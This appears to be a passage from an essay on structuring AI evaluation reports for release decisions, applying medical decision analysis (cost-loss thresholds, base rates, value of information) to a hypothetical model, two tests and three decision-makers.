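| Uncertainty | In trials, test B caught 19 of 20 harmful models (plausible hit rate: 76% to 99%) and flagged 18 of 60 harmless ones (plausible false alarm rate: 20% to 43%). The base rate is a judgment and could be as low as 2%, which would put the chance of harm at about 6%. |
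| What would change the choice | After a clean result, the regulator would not have required the filter. At a base rate of 10%, neither result would change the other two choices. |
| Whom the test serves | At a base rate of 10%, decision-makers with ratios between 0.8% and 26%. |
| Gaps | Nobody has measured how many attacks the filter stops, or tried the model with better supporting software. |
| Next test | Test A, which could change the developer's choice. |

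The report would also include a table of choices at a base rate of 10%:

| Decision-maker | Ratio | Without a test | After a flag (26%) | After a clean result (0.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments company | 0.005 | Filter | Filter | Filter |
| Regulator | 0.05 | Filter | Filter | No filter |
| Developer | 0.30 | No filter | No filter | No filter |

Only the regulator's choice depends on the test. A clean result leaves a 0.8% chance of harm, still above the payments company's threshold of 0.5%. A flag raises the chance to 26%, still below the developer's threshold of 30%.

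### The decision and the test's role in it

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends recording what the decision is, who makes it, what it is for, what a mistake would lead to and whether the decision is reversible. In a 12-week role-play exercise, a team of four considered whether an imaginary robotics company could let an AI agent write its product code. They could not make a convincing safety case for deployment, so they changed the question to whether the company should keep investing in safety controls and evidence. A mistake on that question would matter less because the company could restart the work.

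A decision-maker needs a result more urgently when a release is hard to reverse. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can add the filter a month after release. If it makes the model downloadable, people can keep using the unfiltered version, so the regulator has more reason to insist on a test before release.

The report should also make the test's role clear, as *From More to Better* advises based on a 2026 roundtable of academics and technology companies. A flag from test B is enough for the regulator to block an unfiltered release, but the developer treats it only as a reason to run test A.

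### Where the cost-loss ratios come from

Evaluators cannot know what an attack would cost each company that reads their report, but they can publish the range of ratios for which the test could change a decision. For test B, that range is 0.8% to 26%. Readers then need to know only whether their own ratio falls inside it.

Medical researchers do something similar when patients' preferences differ. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give an invented example about which men should have a biopsy for prostate cancer. They consider it unreasonable to demand more than a 20% risk of dangerous cancer before doing a biopsy, so they compare the options only up to that threshold. A prediction model is best over most of the range. The payments company is in the same position as a doctor with a threshold below about 2%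 or 3%, who should instead offer every man a biopsy.

A decision-maker who cannot put a price on the harm may still be able to state a threshold. In the same example, a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. Evaluators could ask a regulator how many models it would filter, at most, to stop one attack, and an answer of 20 would mean a threshold of 5%. *Application of GRADE* describes asking a panel of experts on cow's milk allergy for the thresholds at which they would start treatment or rule the allergy out.

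A developer might choose its stated costs to justify a release. At a 26% chance of harm, skipping the filter makes sense for a developer that would lose less than about £11.5 million from an attack (£3 million divided by 0.26). A developer that expected to lose £20 million could report £10 million and skip the filter.

To make this harder, the developer should set its costs before the test and have outsiders review them. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends that medical researchers talk to clinical experts and patients, then choose their thresholds before analysing a model's usefulness. *The AI Evaluability Gap* similarly calls for organisations to decide in advance how much confidence a decision requires, based on the stakes.

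Evaluators can also fix a range of thresholds in advance. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* shows a model's net benefit at thresholds from 5% to 95%, but its authors had committed to drawing conclusions only from thresholds between 5% and 30%.

Fixing the costs early is not enough, because a developer that already expects a flag can choose a low figure from the start. The report should therefore also publish the break-even loss of £11.5 million, so that readers can judge whether an attack could plausibly cost the developer so little.

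### The chance of harm after a result

The report states the 26% directly because people are bad at working it out from a hit rate. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 of 100 doctors put the chance of disease after a positive mammogram at 70% to 80%, when it was 7.8%. A committee told only that test B catches 95% of harmful models could easily make the same mistake.

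The counts in the result line show where the 26% comes from. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* cites a meta-analysis in which only 4% of participants correctly solved problems of this kind. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) reports that people reason better with counts of cases than with probabilities. In LeClerc's road-salting game, counts worked hardly better than percentages, but the players already had the final probability instead of having to calculate it. A report that gives both the probability and the counts covers both situations.

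The uncertainty line helps readers see whether doubts about the test should affect their choice. If test B's hit rate were only 76% and its false alarm rate were 43%, the chance of harm would be 16% after a flag and 4.5% after a clean result. The regulator would still require the filter after a flag and drop it after a clean result.

The other two decision-makers are closer to the point where their decisions would change. If the hit rate were above about 97%, the payments company could safely skip the filter after a clean result. If the false alarm rate were below about 25%, the developer should add the filter after a flag. Both figures are within the plausible ranges from the trials.

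### Reporting an unknown base rate

If the base rate were 2%, test B would flag 313 of every 1,000 models, of which 19 would be harmful. It would clear 687, of which 1 would be harmful. A flagged model would have about a 6.1% chance of being harmful, and a cleared model about a 0.15% chance.

| Decision-maker | Without a test | After a flag (6.1%) | After a clean result (0.15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
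| Payments company | Filter | Filter | No filter |
| Regulator | No filter | Filter | No filter |
| Developer | No filter | No filter | No filter |

The test is now useful to the payments company as well as the regulator. Because test B flagged this model, each decision-maker's best choice is the same whether the base rate is 2% or 10%, so they can act without agreeing on it. If test B had cleared the model, the payments company's best choice would have depended on which base rate was right.

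Evaluators can make this clear by reporting the range of base rates within which the test could change each choice. The limits, expressed as odds, are

lower limit = [r/(1 − r)] × F/H

upper limit = [r/(1 − r)] × (1 − F)/(1 − H)

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them into a base rate.

| Decision-maker | Never filter if the base rate is below | Always filter if it is above |
|---|---|---|
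| Payments company | 0.16% | 6.6% |
| Regulator | 1.6% | 42% |
| Developer | 12% | 86% |

Doctors use a similar method. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* credits Pauker and Kassirer with introducing the two limits, the test threshold and the test-treatment threshold. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains their use. Where malaria is common and no test is available, a child's fever is enough to justify treatment, because the disease can be fatal and treatment is fairly cheap. A test makes sense only if its result might change that decision.

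A graph could show the same information for every base rate. *Interactive visualisation for interpreting diagnostic test accuracy study results* (Fanshawe, Power and colleagues, 2018) presents two free online tools that compare the probability of disease after each test result with thresholds for action. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* also suggests reporting this probability as a range. It cites research showing that doctors overestimate how much a positive result raises the probability of disease, especially when the disease is rare. Readers of AI evaluations may need the same help interpreting positive results for rare harms.

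### Whether a switch to test A is an improvement

Calculating the value of information shows who would gain from a switch:

value of information = expense of the best choice now − average expense of the best choices after each result

If 10% of models are harmful, the regulator's best choice without a test is to filter every model, a burden equal to 0.05 of the loss from an attack. With test B, it would filter the 36.5% of models that the test flags and suffer attacks from the 0.5% that are harmful but cleared. With test A, it would filter 10.5% and suffer attacks from 4%.

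test B: 0.05 − (0.365 × 0.05 + 0.005) = about 0.027

test A: 0.05 − (0.105 × 0.05 + 0.040) = about 0.005

With a loss of £60 million, test B is worth about £1.6 million per model to the regulator and test A about £0.3 million. If either test costs more than this, the regulator would be better off without it. The next table repeats the calculation for everybody, assuming they are free to ignore the result.

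| Decision-maker | Test B, 10% base rate | Test A, 10% base rate | Test B, 2% base rate | Test A, 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments company | 0 | 0 | £1.46 million | 0 |
| Regulator | £1.61 million | £0.29 million | £0.20 million | £0.54 million |
| Developer | 0 | £0.29 million | 0 | 0 |

Test A is more accurate at both base rates, but evaluators should not report switching to it as an improvement for everyone. At a 10% base rate, the switch helps the developer but costs the regulator about £1.3 million per model. At 2%, it helps the regulator but hurts the payments company. The regulator should prefer test A only if the base rate is below about 3.6%.

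One recommendation that Reuel and colleagues collected is that evaluators should name their audience, the decisions their results should inform, and the uses to avoid. Evaluators who switched to test A could follow it by telling the regulator to keep using test B unless fewer than 3.6% of models are harmful. If they can afford both tests, they could publish both results and avoid the conflict.

### What to test next

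The same calculation can help choose a follow-up test. Suppose that, for models of the same kind, test A's errors are unrelated to test B's. If test A also flagged this model, the chance of harm would rise from 26% to 81%, and the developer should add the filter. If test A cleared it, the chance would fall to 13%, and the developer should not add it. Running test A would be worth about £1 million to the developer, though less if the two tests share weaknesses.

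The follow-up would be worth nothing to the regulator or the payments company, because even 13% is above their thresholds. A clean result from the next test would have to cut the odds of harm nearly sevenfold to change the regulator's choice.

Evaluators could also try test B on more models whose danger they already know. *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calculates the value of this kind of checking in medicine. They tested a model that predicts death after a heart attack on 500 American patients, with a treatment threshold of 2%. Using the model gained the equivalent of two true positives per 1,000 decisions compared with treating everybody, but there was about a 24% chance that treating everybody was really better.

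Sadatsafavi and colleagues would still recommend the model, because it has the highest expected benefit. They treat the doubt as a possible reason for more research. Removing the doubt would gain another 0.5 true positives per 1,000 decisions, or about 400 a year across the United States. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* applies the same idea to a further sample of a chosen size. AI evaluators would spread the cost of more trials over far fewer decisions, but each decision could involve much larger losses.

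The gaps line should show which gaps could change the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* suggests that decision-makers list what they do not understand and note whether their decision depends on it. For example, nobody has measured what share of attacks the filter stops. If the chance of harm is 26%, the filter is worthwhile to the regulator if it stops more than about 19% of attacks, so the regulator could reasonably go ahead without knowing the share. If the chance is 6.1%, the filter would have to stop about 82%, and the regulator should find out the share before deciding.

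A report also needs to say when its result stops applying. In the role-play exercise, the safety claim covered one version of the model with particular supporting software and permissions, and any change to these required a new evaluation. For systems already in use, Zhang and Esposito derive a rule for how often to repeat an evaluation:

best interval in weeks = √[2c/(κq)]

Here c is the cost of an evaluation, q is the variance that each week adds to the estimate, and κ is the weekly cost of each unit of variance. If q were four times as large, the firm should evaluate twice as often. The rule assumes that sampling error is small and that the firm can make any repairs the results show are needed.

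### Results that change nothing

If reports focus on decisions, developers might withhold results that do not affect their own decisions. At a base rate of 10%, this developer would release the model without a filter whatever test B showed, so it could call the test irrelevant and leave it out. But the regulator needs the result now, and the payments company might need it later if new evidence lowered the base rate to 2%. The developer should publish the result and state whose decision it could change. If the details would help attackers, the developer can publish the result without the method.

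*From More to Better* makes a similar argument about product experiments. An experiment that does not justify a launch can still rule out an explanation or guide the next test. If companies do not record inconclusive and abandoned work, their records will mostly contain successes and memorable failures.

The roundtable participants who wrote it agreed that such records are valuable but disagreed about how much detail to require. Some wanted experimenters to state their hypotheses in a set format before each test. Others worried about false precision and careless answers from annoyed colleagues. These risks are a reason to keep the report to one page.

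### Which recommendations have evidence behind them

| Recommendation | Support so far |
|---|---|
| State the chance of harm | Experiments with students, including LeClerc's road-salting game |
| Show counts of models | Experiments on reasoning from test results |
| Report ranges of ratios and base rates | Inference from theory, plus medical practice |
| Fix costs early and have outsiders review them | Advice from medical researchers on setting thresholds early; inference for AI and for outside review |
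| Record the decision and its reversibility | One role-play exercise |
| Give each test a role | Opinion from the roundtable |
| Calculate the value of a switch or follow-up test | Theory, with worked examples from medical data |
| Publish results that change nothing | Inference from theory, plus opinion from the roundtable |

The experiments did not involve release committees, and nobody has tested the report as a whole. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes ways to check whether decision-makers understand a safety case, but does not test them. In one check, an expert changes a figure and asks the decision-maker to predict the consequence. For example, evaluators could tell the developer's committee that test B's false alarm rate had fallen from 30% to 20%, and ask whether the flagged model now needs a filter. The correct answer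 is yes, because the chance of harm would be about 35%, above the developer's threshold of 30%.
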